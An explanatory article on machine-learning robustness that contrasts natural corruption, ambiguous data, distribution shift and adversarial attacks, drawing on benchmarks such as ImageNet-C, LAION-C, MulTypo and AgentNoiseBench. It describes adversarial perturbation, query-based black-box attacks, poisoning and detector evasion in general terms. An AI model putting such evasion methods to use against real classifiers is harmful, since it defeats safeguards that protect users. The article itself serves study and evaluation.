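# Natural noise, ambiguous data and distribution shift in machine learning, compared with adversarial attacks

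## What separates noise, ambiguity, shift and attack

In machine learning, *robustness* means that a system keeps working acceptably when its inputs or its surroundings change. Many of these changes are unintended, as when a lens fogs over, a typist slips, or a post office starts to handle mail from a country whose handwriting was missing from the training data. Some inputs are hard because they have more than one right answer. Sometimes a person deliberately searches for an input, or plants a training example, that will make the system fail. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *non-adversarial* robustness, where the cause of the change is natural, from *adversarial* robustness, where it is deliberate. It also warns that good results under one type of change do not establish robustness under the others.

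### The classifier and its attacker

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a system that reads handwritten digits takes a small greyscale picture and returns a digit from 0 to 9. In MNIST, the standard collection of such pictures, each picture has 28 by 28 pixels, so $x$ is a list of 784 brightness values, which can range from 0 (black) to 1 (white) after scaling. The correct label is $y$. Pairs $(x, y)$ come from a distribution $P$, which gives the probability of each combination of picture and label. Developers don't know $P$, but they have a sample from it. They fit the classifier to one part of the sample (training time) and estimate the *error rate*, the share of wrong answers, on the rest. They then use the classifier on new pictures (time of use, or deployment).

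The inputs on which $f$ is wrong form its *error set*. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this term to describe random and deliberate failures with the same notation. Random noise lands in the error set with some probability, while an attacker wants to know how far a given input is from the nearest point in the set.

Measuring "how far" requires a *norm*, a rule for the size of a change $\delta$ to the input. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm, so a budget is hard to interpret without its norm. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ under $\ell_\infty$, an attacker may shift all 784 pixels by a tenth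 of the brightness range, and the $\ell_2$ length of that change is $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state a *threat model* for every defence, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which pixel changes raise its error fastest. A black-box attacker can at most submit pictures and look at the answers. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST.

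### Four sevens

Someone writes a 7 on an envelope and the scanner blurs it. The blur is a *corruption*, which means it degrades the image without changing the correct answer. The scanner would have blurred the 7 in the same way whatever software read the image.

On the next envelope, the trouble is in the data: the top stroke is so short that the figure lies halfway between a 1 and a 7. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, write $P(c \mid x)$ for the probability that a picture $x$ is of class $c$, and count the picture as truly ambiguous when at least two classes have a probability above zero. Suppose that of all the people who draw exactly this figure, 60% mean a 7 and 40% mean a 1. The best possible reader answers "7" and is wrong 40% of the time, and no extra training will help. (Later sections cover such label distributions and the Bayes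 error, the error floor they impose.) Read literally, the definition is very wide, since a figure is ambiguous even if only one writer in a million means a different digit by it. In practice, Weiss and colleagues kept only ambiguous test pictures whose two class probabilities differed by at most 0.25.

A third envelope comes from a country where people write the 7 with a short bar through its stem. Any clerk there can read it at once, but the training data had no crossed sevens. The picture is *out-of-distribution*, meaning that inputs of its kind were missing or rare in training. A steady stream of such envelopes is a *distribution shift*, meaning that the joint distribution of inputs and labels in use has changed from $P$ to another distribution $Q$.

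The fourth 7 looks ordinary but contains an *adversarial perturbation*. Someone took a clean picture and lightened some pixels and darkened others to fool this particular model, keeping every change within $\epsilon$. A person still reads the digit as 7, but the model classifies it as 1.

Mislabelled and invalid data are easy to confuse with ambiguous data. A *mislabelled* example is a clear 7 labelled as a 1, so the recorded label has probability zero of being right. An *invalid* input, such as a coffee stain, has no right label at all. Weiss and colleagues use a medical example to show why a system should treat different kinds of problem input differently. If a scan shows a kind of implant missing from the training data, the system should send it to a human expert, whose label can then improve the model. If a scan contains too little information to decide, the system should report a probability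 that reflects the uncertainty. If a picture is not a scan, the system should refuse it and raise an alert.

Weiss and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" more broadly than the crossed 7 suggests, since they include both corrupted and adversarial pictures. In that sense the categories overlap, because the blurred 7 and the doctored 7 are both unlike anything in the training data. Weiss and colleagues distinguish the two by how they are made, defining corruption as a realistic change to data made without reference to a model, and adversarial data as the result of a minimal change meant to fool a specific model.

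Ambiguity also differs from a model's uncertainty. Every classifier has a decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another, and its outputs are uncertain for images near that boundary. Retraining moves the boundary but doesn't change which images are ambiguous, because ambiguity is a property of the task. Weiss and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf classifier on the 10,000 MNIST test images and took the 300 with the most uncertain outputs. From these they picked by hand the 18 that looked most ambiguous, and only a few of those clearly were. Some of the other 282 were invalid, and others were good digits that this model handled badly.

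### Four ways to average

Each way of going wrong has its own measure of risk. With error as the only loss, they are:

1. Ordinary risk: $R(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[f(x) \neq y]$
2. Corruption risk: $R_C(f) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\; \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[f(c(x)) \neq y]$
3. Risk under shift: $R_Q(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[f(x) \neq y]$
4. Adversarial risk: $R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \neq y\}\right]$

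Ordinary risk is the average error over the pictures the developers expected. It already includes ambiguity, since even the best $f$ is wrong about the halfway figure 40% of the time. Corruption risk is the error rate on pictures drawn from $P$ and then altered by a corruption $c$ (such as blur, fog or bad compression), which is drawn from a collection $C$ with roughly its real-world frequency. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) proposed this measure in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, but expressed it as accuracy instead of error. Risk under shift uses the ordinary formula with a new distribution in place of $P$.

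Adversarial risk takes a maximum over the permitted changes. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not, so the maximum is 1 if any permitted change makes the model misread that picture. Suppose that for every 7 in the test set, one permitted change in a thousand causes an error. Changes drawn at random will then fool the model 0.1% of the time, so the risk under random noise is 0.001. An attacker who can find the bad change will always fool it, so the adversarial risk is 1, even though the model and its error set are the same.

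It also matters whether the maximum is taken inside or outside the probability. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness with the optimisation outside, which taken literally means that one perturbation is added to every picture. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) puts it inside, as in formula 4, so the attacker can tailor the perturbation to each picture. The resulting risk is at least as high as with a shared perturbation. Shared perturbations that fool models on most images do exist, but they are a special case.

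Adversarial risk measures the worst case within the attacker's budget, so it covers ordinary risk, where nothing is changed, but not corruption or shift. A heavy blur can change the pixels at the edge of a stroke by half the brightness range, far more than $\epsilon = 0.1$, and a bar across the stem changes some pixels completely. A model that makes no errors within $\epsilon$ could still fail on both. Raising $\epsilon$ until it covers everything does not work, because a large enough budget lets the attacker erase the 7 and draw a 1, which makes "1" the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues therefore require a budget small enough that the true label stays fixed.

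The risks also differ in how easily they can be measured. As Carlini and colleagues point out, researchers can often estimate average-case robustness by taking the mean over a few hundred or a few thousand random samples. The maximum is usually intractable to calculate exactly, so researchers run an attack and count its successes. Any particular attack gives only a lower bound, which can be far below the true risk, because a better attack may succeed where it failed. Uesato and colleagues re-tested a published defence for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with changes of at most 2 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. The defence kept 75% accuracy under attack in the original kind of evaluation, but 0% under a stronger attack.

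Adversarial risk takes the worst case over $\delta$ but still averages over $x$. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the example of 90% robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 4/255$, a figure that doesn't identify the samples that are easiest to attack. An attacker who can choose which sample to alter will choose one of those.

### Who moves last

The formulas reflect a difference in the order of events. The distributions of the scanner's blur and the foreign 7 don't depend on which model the post office installs, so they stay the same if it replaces $f$ with a better one. An attacker chooses an input after seeing or querying $f$, and can choose again when $f$ changes. *SoK* (2024), a survey that treats adversarial examples as a security game, emphasizes which player moves first and whether the game is repeated.

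An attacker can reuse an input that works. If a random smudge causes one misreading, the next letter has a different smudge, whereas a doctored 7 that fools a fixed model will fool it every time anyone submits it. Randomising the defence does not necessarily fix this. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) describes how an attacker can keep querying a randomised defence until it fails, and so do better than against a deterministic version of the same defence. If a given picture gets through 5% of the time, independently on each try, the probability that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

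Searching for bad inputs is also useful outside security. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas a deliberate search may find one quickly. If a strong search finds no failures, that is good evidence against accidental failures too, at least within the range of changes it covered.

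| Cause | The 7 | Who or what chooses | Does the choice depend on the model? | When it acts | Does the right answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Blurred by the scanner | Equipment, weather, chance | No | Mostly in use, sometimes in training data | Yes |
| Ambiguity | Halfway between 1 and 7 | The writer's hand | No | Training and use | There is more than one |
| Mislabelling | Clear 7 filed as a 1 | An annotator's slip | No | Training, and in test sets | Yes, but the record is wrong |
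| Distribution shift | Crossed, from a new country | Events after training | No | In use | Usually; not if the meaning of the figure changes |
| Adversarial perturbation | Altered pixel by pixel | An attacker | Yes | In use | Yes, by definition |
| Poisoning | Planted among the training pictures | An attacker | Usually, on what a model will learn | Training, with effects in use | Yes, though the planted label may be false |

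The column about the model does the most to separate the four categories, but its distinctions are a matter of degree. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed the images it was unsure about to human analysts. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these images. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than optimising any pixels. A blur can therefore be accidental or a deliberate attempt to evade detection, and it may not be possible to tell which from the image alone. Even without access to the detector, a phisher can guess that a blurred logo will help.

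### A hard case: ImageNet-A

Someone can also select inputs that a model gets wrong, without altering them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a test set this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded photographs that users of sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist had tagged with the names of 200 ImageNet classes, and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They deleted a photograph if either model classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then took a varied shortlist from the remainder. To keep out ambiguous images, graduate students who had memorised the classes picked clear pictures that fitted only one class.

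ImageNet-A contains 7,500 images. Its 80 dragonfly images came from 81,413 photographs, of which 8,925 passed the filter and 1,452 were shortlisted. The builders estimated that the students classified about 90% of the full set correctly. DenseNet-121, a network with a different design that was not used in the selection, classified about 2% correctly. Ordinary classifiers of the time scored 90% or more on normal photographs of the same classes.

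These photographs are not adversarial perturbations, but they are not a sample of what cameras happen to produce either, because a model was used to select them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) counts ImageNet-A among natural shifts, because its images are unmodified, but gives it a category of its own, "adversarially filtered". The results justify the separate category, because they show the effect of the selection. The paper plots many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, and the curve bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the model used for selection. Weaker models did little better than chance, and stronger ones improved steeply. Test sets that other researchers had gathered without such a filter gave something close to a straight line.

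ImageNet-A is best described as a distribution $Q$ that depends on a model. It is a worst case by construction for the ResNet-50s used to filter its images, so their near-zero score on it is expected. For any other model it is a fixed shift, and a hard one because different networks share many weaknesses. It cannot provide a failure rate for everyday photographs, because the filter removed 89% of the dragonflies before anyone began to choose by eye. It also shows that an attacker with query access and enough images could do damage without editing any of them.

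### Two research traditions

The study of attacks grew out of security problems in which opponents were already active. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to a theoretical paper from 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently showed how to compute adversarial inputs by following a model's gradients. Security researchers expect work on attacks to involve a plausible opponent. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules in a security context should give at least one motivating example. Flaws that arise without an adversary fall outside this field, and the NIST taxonomy explicitly excludes them.

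Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech recognition research paid more attention to street noise, background chatter and wind than to adversarial audio, because these noises were everywhere and unsolved. Image recognition research did the opposite, to the point that "robustness" often came to mean only adversarial robustness. In the same year, Ford and colleagues found that separate groups of researchers were studying the two kinds of error, and that those who built defences against attacks seldom measured performance on corrupted images.

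European law has a similar division. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) connects the article's fourth paragraph, on robustness, with unintentional causes and its fifth, on cybersecurity, with deliberate ones.

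## Noise in images, text and tool outputs

To measure how well a model copes with accidental noise, researchers need many noisy inputs with known answers. Gathering and labelling these by hand is slow, so researchers usually take a clean test set that already has answers and corrupt its inputs with a program. A good program imitates accidents that really happen, leaves the right answer unchanged and, like natural noise, doesn't depend on the model being tested. Benchmarks for images, text and agents meet these conditions to different degrees, so their scores mean different things.

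### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

For years, the standard test for images was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built in 2019 from the ImageNet validation photographs. Its 15 types of corruption fall into four groups. Three are pixel noise, including the grain of pictures taken in poor light and the stray coloured dots that bit errors can cause. Four are blurs, from an unfocused lens, frosted glass, a shaking camera or a camera moving towards its subject. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The digital group contains changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type comes in five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the photographs. The programs add some randomness where they can, so the fog, for example, differs from picture to picture.

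Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training models on these corruptions because they wanted to know how a model handles noise that wasn't in its training data. People handle unfamiliar noise well, and can usually still recognise a dog in a photo with a filter they haven't seen before.

Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. The score allows for this by comparing each model with AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. For a corruption $c$, testers measure the model's error rate $E_{s,c}$ at each severity $s$, add up the five rates, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The result is the *corruption error*:

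$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

In an invented example, a model gets 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of the pictures wrong as fog thickens, and AlexNet gets 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95% wrong. The sums are 200 and 395, so the model's corruption error for fog is 200/395, or about 51%. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions, so AlexNet scores 100% by construction. In the 2019 results, VGG-19 scored 88.9% and ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. ResNet-50's errors therefore came to about three quarters of AlexNet's, averaged over the corruptions, which is different from misreading 76.7% of the pictures. Its ratios ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass.

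A model can have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate on all pictures, including clean ones. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a *relative* corruption error, which subtracts each model's error on clean pictures before taking the ratio. Suppose that the invented model gets 15% of clean pictures wrong and AlexNet 45%. The fog then adds 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 points to the model's error, a total of 125, and a total of 170 points to AlexNet's. The ratio rises from 51% to about 74%, which means that much of the model's apparent robustness came from its higher accuracy on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real classifiers, which had become far more accurate between AlexNet and ResNet, while their relative robustness had barely changed and had perhaps declined.

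The mCE gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, so frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression, which is far more common. The corruption risk defined in the previous section weights each corruption by how often it occurs. The mCE is therefore useful for ranking models on a fixed list of corruptions, but it does not measure how often a model will fail on images from a particular camera.

A companion test called ImageNet-P measures how steady a model's answers are. Each sequence starts from a clean photograph and alters it slightly over more than 30 frames, for example by sliding it sideways one pixel at a time. The *flip probability* is the share of steps at which the model changes its answer, so 3 changes over 30 steps give 10%. The calculation needs no labels, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in every frame gets a perfect score.

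### The JPEG trap

The released ImageNet-C images differ slightly from what the corruption programs produce, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues found that this difference can sharply reduce accuracy. They trained Inception v3, another image classifier, on photographs with added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a separate random amount drawn from a bell curve. They then tested the model on the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise. It was right 57% of the time when they added the noise in memory and passed the image straight to the model, but only 10% of the time on the released files.

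People can barely see the difference between the two versions. In one example, the model labelled a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed copy "submarine" with 52%.

The averages over all five severities of Gaussian noise show which model suffered:

| Inception v3 | Noise added in memory | Released JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.3% right | 36.6% right |
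| Trained with Gaussian noise | 67.5% right | 40.3% right |

Training with noise raised accuracy by 27 points when the noise was applied in memory, but by less than 4 points on the compressed files. Compression alone does not explain the difference, because on the benchmark's separate JPEG corruption, applied in memory, the noise-trained model was right 63.6% of the time and the ordinary one 56.2%. The noise-trained model handled noise and compression separately, but did badly when noise was followed by compression. A likely explanation is that it had learned to handle noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, and compression makes neighbouring pixels depend on each other.

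ImageNet-C scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the images. Tests with simulated noise can also mislead more generally. A camera adds grain and then saves a JPEG, so the released files are arguably more realistic than images with noise added in memory and no compression afterward. A developer who had tested only in memory would have greatly overestimated how well the model would perform.

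### When the noise is no longer new

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corruptions in their test, ImageNet-C. This was easy while researchers trained on ImageNet, a curated set of mostly clean photographs, but became almost impossible once they used pictures collected wholesale from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related ideas. They easily found blurred, noisy, foggy and badly compressed pictures much like those in the test. A high score from a model trained on such data may therefore reflect familiarity with the test corruptions rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar noise.

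Two further measurements support the suspicion. Large recent models kept high accuracy on ImageNet-C, with little decline as the severity rose, so the test no longer separated them well. Li and colleagues also compared the image collections using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features a neural network computes from them. The distance from LAION was about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to their own new test set, LAION-C. These results don't prove that exposure produced the good scores, but it remains a possible explanation.

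LAION-C uses six distortions that are too strange to be common even on the web. Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five intensities to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, producing about 131,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models on the full set, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample.

A distorted picture can be hard to classify because the distortion is unfamiliar or because it removes the information needed to identify the object. To check for the second possibility, one large model was trained further on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose sharply on five of the six distortions and was already high on the sixth, the luminance checkerboard, so the pictures still contained enough information to name the object most of the time.

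| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Accuracy before extra training | Accuracy after | Best model against best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical strokes replace its surface | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar; person ahead at the top intensity |
| Glitched | Strips slide sideways and colours separate | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
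| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become alternately lighter and darker | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model far ahead |
| Geometric shapes | Circles, stars and squares cover it | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model far ahead |
| Stickers | Patches from other images cover it | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model far ahead |

The last column comes from a laboratory experiment. Nineteen students sat in a dark room and saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and together they completed 11,400 trials. The best model matched the best person on three distortions and easily beat that person on the other three, whereas people had done far better than the best models in similar experiments a few years earlier.

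The comparison is limited because it sets the best of dozens of models against the best of 19 people in each condition, and the people had to answer quickly. The models also make different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured this with *error consistency*, which is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 if their failures overlap only as much as chance predicts. If two observers are each right 80% of the time, they would both be right or both be wrong on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pictures by chance. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 80%, their consistency is $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.38. Consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues suspect that models use background pixels and other cues that people ignore.

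LAION-C sacrifices realism to make its distortions unfamiliar, for example by turning photos into mosaics. Models also influenced its design slightly more than they influenced ImageNet-C's, because it uses distortions that challenged existing models and sets the top intensity so that either people or the model ViT-B could only guess. It wasn't built by searching for pictures that a model gets wrong, as ImageNet-A was. But overall accuracy still depends on the difficulty chosen for the test, so only comparisons between models, or between models and people, are very informative.

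### Slips of the keyboard

Typing errors are a natural form of noise in text, as blur is in photographs. Many studies simulate them by changing letters at random, which is easy but produces errors that few typists make. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, which generates more realistic errors using each language's keyboard layout.

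MulTypo takes a text and a typo rate, and multiplies the rate by the number of words to get the number of typos, so a 50-word question at 10% gets five. It chooses words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as a four-letter word. It favours later letters within the word, because people make more mistakes there. It then makes one of four errors: it replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key ("ideaa" for "ideas"), inserts an extra letter ("greenm"), drops one ("coorless") or swaps two ("furioulsy"). It swaps letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands, since such swaps usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It leaves numbers alone, because altering them could change the right answer. Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the errors slightly less realistic.

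At least 15 participants per language judged whether sentences looked natural, 15 from MulTypo and 15 from a generator that ignored the keyboard. In English, they accepted as natural an average of 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the others. Arabic was the only language in which MulTypo did no better.

The main experiment covered 12 languages and 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues put typos into the test questions at rates of 10, 40 and 70% but left the instructions clean. The 70% rate, or seven typos for every ten words, is far worse than ordinary typing, so the results at 10% are the most relevant to everyday use.

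At that rate the damage was modest and depended on the task. The Qwen models' scores hardly changed on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from just over 50% to about 45% on reading comprehension. Mathematical word problems were affected more, with Qwen's accuracy dropping from around 40% to around 27% at the 70% rate. A model can misread several words and still judge the gist of two sentences correctly, but one misread word can spoil a whole chain of reasoning.

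Larger models were more robust in two of the three families. The smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score at the 10% rate, and the largest lost 3.7%. OLMo showed a similar pattern, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of the Gemma and Qwen models but didn't narrow the gap between clean and mistyped questions. Training the models to follow instructions had much the same effect.

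The effect of typos also varied by language. Qwen lost 5.6% of its score in English and 17.5% in Bengali, while Gemma did very slightly better in English with typos than without. Models have probably seen a lot of mistyped English and much less mistyped Bengali. If so, English typos, like the blur in ImageNet-C, are a kind of noise already familiar from training.

Zhao and colleagues also compared MulTypo with real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history, collected in a dataset called WikiTypos. They ran one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on four languages, using three sources of error. These are its scores on the mathematical problems:

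| Typo rate | Random letter changes | Real Wikipedia edits | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

At the 10% rate, MulTypo's effects were very close to those of the real edits, while the random changes were clearly too harsh. At higher rates MulTypo was much milder than either, and at 70% this was true of all five tasks compared. Zhao and colleagues say its effects generally fall between those of the other two, which doesn't fit these figures well. Some of the difference probably arises because WikiTypos includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning. MulTypo also protects numbers, which may reduce the damage on arithmetic. An accuracy drop reported at a 40% typo rate, for example, means little unless the generator is named.

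MulTypo is built on the assumption that each key press puts a letter on the screen, which isn't how Japanese is usually typed. People usually type the sound of a word in Roman letters, and a program called an input method editor converts it into Japanese characters, so a single slip can change the whole word. Someone who wants *sanka* (participation) but types "sanak" may get two unrelated characters followed by a stray "k".

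In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. They simulated five kinds of error, altering about 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question, and left the answer choices unchanged.

| Error | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.609 |
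| Two keys swapped before conversion | 0.562 |
| One wrong key before conversion | 0.542 |
| Right sound, wrong word chosen | 0.605 |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 0.609 |
| Wide letters and digits instead of narrow ones | 0.610 |

Only the first two kinds of error did much harm. They turn a word into nonsense, so the model has to work from what remains. Replacing a word with a wrong one that sounds the same had almost no effect, though it looks worse to a human reader. In one question, "currently" became "original sin", which is also pronounced *genzai*, but a model still picked the right games console because the rest of the sentence supplied the meaning.

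The near-zero results may overstate robustness. The wrong-word errors came from a fixed list of sound-alike words, and two of the other kinds of error affect only Roman letters or digits, so questions without any of these had little or nothing to corrupt. The difference between 0.609 and 0.605 is also only about 17 answers out of 4,224.

The drop in scores from swapped keys varied widely between question sets. It was 11 points on common-sense questions and 2.5 points on a set of academic ones. Step-by-step reasoning did not provide much protection either. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, fell from 0.708 to 0.615 when the questions contained wrong keys. Mibayashi and Ohshima limited it to 1,024 tokens (word pieces) for its reasoning and answer, so a higher limit might have helped.

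Both typing studies used fairly small open models, and their results don't transfer directly to the largest commercial ones. Neither study covers typing on phones, where autocorrect adds its own errors.

### Muddled users and broken tools

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and calls outside tools, such as a booking system or a search engine. Noise can reach it through the user or through the tools, and an early error can spread to every later step. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, studied logs of real conversations between users and agents to find out which kinds of noise were common and costly. They sorted these into two groups:

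- User noise: vague instructions, contradictions, irrelevant detail, changes of topic, and attempts to probe the limits of what the agent knows.
- Tool noise: calls that fail, incomplete replies, wrong facts, misleading content, and floods of useless data.

(Vague instructions can leave a question with more than one right answer, which is the subject of a later section. Here the intended task stayed the same.)

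Wang and colleagues then added this noise to existing tests and ran 24 models, four times on each task. One of the tests, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. Its scores are the share of tasks that the agent completed:

| Model | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (thinking) | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
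| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Noise cut the clean score by an average of 20.8% across all models and tests. Tool noise was usually worse than user noise. GPT-5.2 succeeded a ninth less often with muddled users and a quarter less often with faulty tools. An agent can often guess what a confused customer meant, but it can't guess a departure time that the airline's system failed to return. Failed calls were the most damaging tool fault, and contradictions were the most damaging user fault. Noise in the middle of a task hurt more than noise at the start or the end.

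Noise also changed the ranking, with Qwen3-Max leading without it but falling behind GPT-5.2, Claude and o3 when the tools malfunctioned. Models that reason at length were no more robust in relative terms than those that don't, and in most settings they were less robust. Wang and colleagues read the reasoning and found that models often mistook the noise for a meaningful clue and built an elaborate but wrong explanation around it.

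These figures do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because of the way Wang and colleagues produced the noise. They had a language model $G$ write it, following a prompt $\theta$, and they adjusted the prompt to do as much harm as possible to a reference agent, for which they name o3:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; L\big(A_{\mathrm{ref}},\, G(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{such that the task stays solvable}$$

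Here $x$ is a user message or a tool reply, $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference agent, and $L$ is the amount by which its performance drops. AgentNoiseBench finds the most harmful prompt, then uses it unchanged for every model. The formula resembles an adversarial attack because it takes a maximum, where corruption risk takes an average, and because it requires the task to stay solvable, which limits the noise as a perturbation budget would. The *types* of noise come from real logs, but the particular examples were chosen by a search against a model. AgentNoiseBench therefore falls between a corruption test and an attack that transfers from one model to another.

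It's unclear how much the search inflated the damage. Under both kinds of noise, o3 lost a smaller share of its performance than the other models in the table, which suggests that the noise didn't exploit weaknesses specific to o3. The search may have found noise that is hard for every agent. A run with an unoptimised prompt would show how much the search added.

### Faults fixed in advance

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents another benchmark, ToolMaze, with 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. It avoids the search by fixing in advance what each fault returns, so every agent gets the same false reply. A fault can be open, such as a "not found" error, or silent, such as a stock count in the right format but with the wrong value. It can also be temporary, so that a second call works, or permanent, so that the agent must find another tool or, if there is none, stop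 and say so.

The models are newer than those in AgentNoiseBench, though later releases have overtaken them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the four fault combinations. The last column shows results when the agent's prompt included a warning that tools might fail and suggestions for recovering.

| Model | No fault | With faults | With faults and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
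| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 21.9 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 26.4 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 31.2 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 31.1 | 40.8 |

These drops are much larger than those in AgentNoiseBench even though nobody tuned the faults against an agent, so noise can evidently be severe without being optimised.

Silent faults reduced task completion more than open ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49% of the tasks when a tool failed openly once, but only 5.75% when the tool silently gave one wrong value, although a second call would have returned the right one. The warning raised these figures to 75.5% and 27.75%. So the agent was often able to recover but didn't detect the fault. The test is fairer if the wrong values were visibly wrong, like a negative stock count, than if they were plausible, like a realistic price that gave the agent no reason to check.

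Larger models were better at completing tasks, but they improved less at recovering from faults. Among the six open models, Zhu and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in size added about 18 points to the success rate without faults and about 5 points to the recovery rate. The ratio between these gains is only a rough guide because it is based on just six models of different makes.

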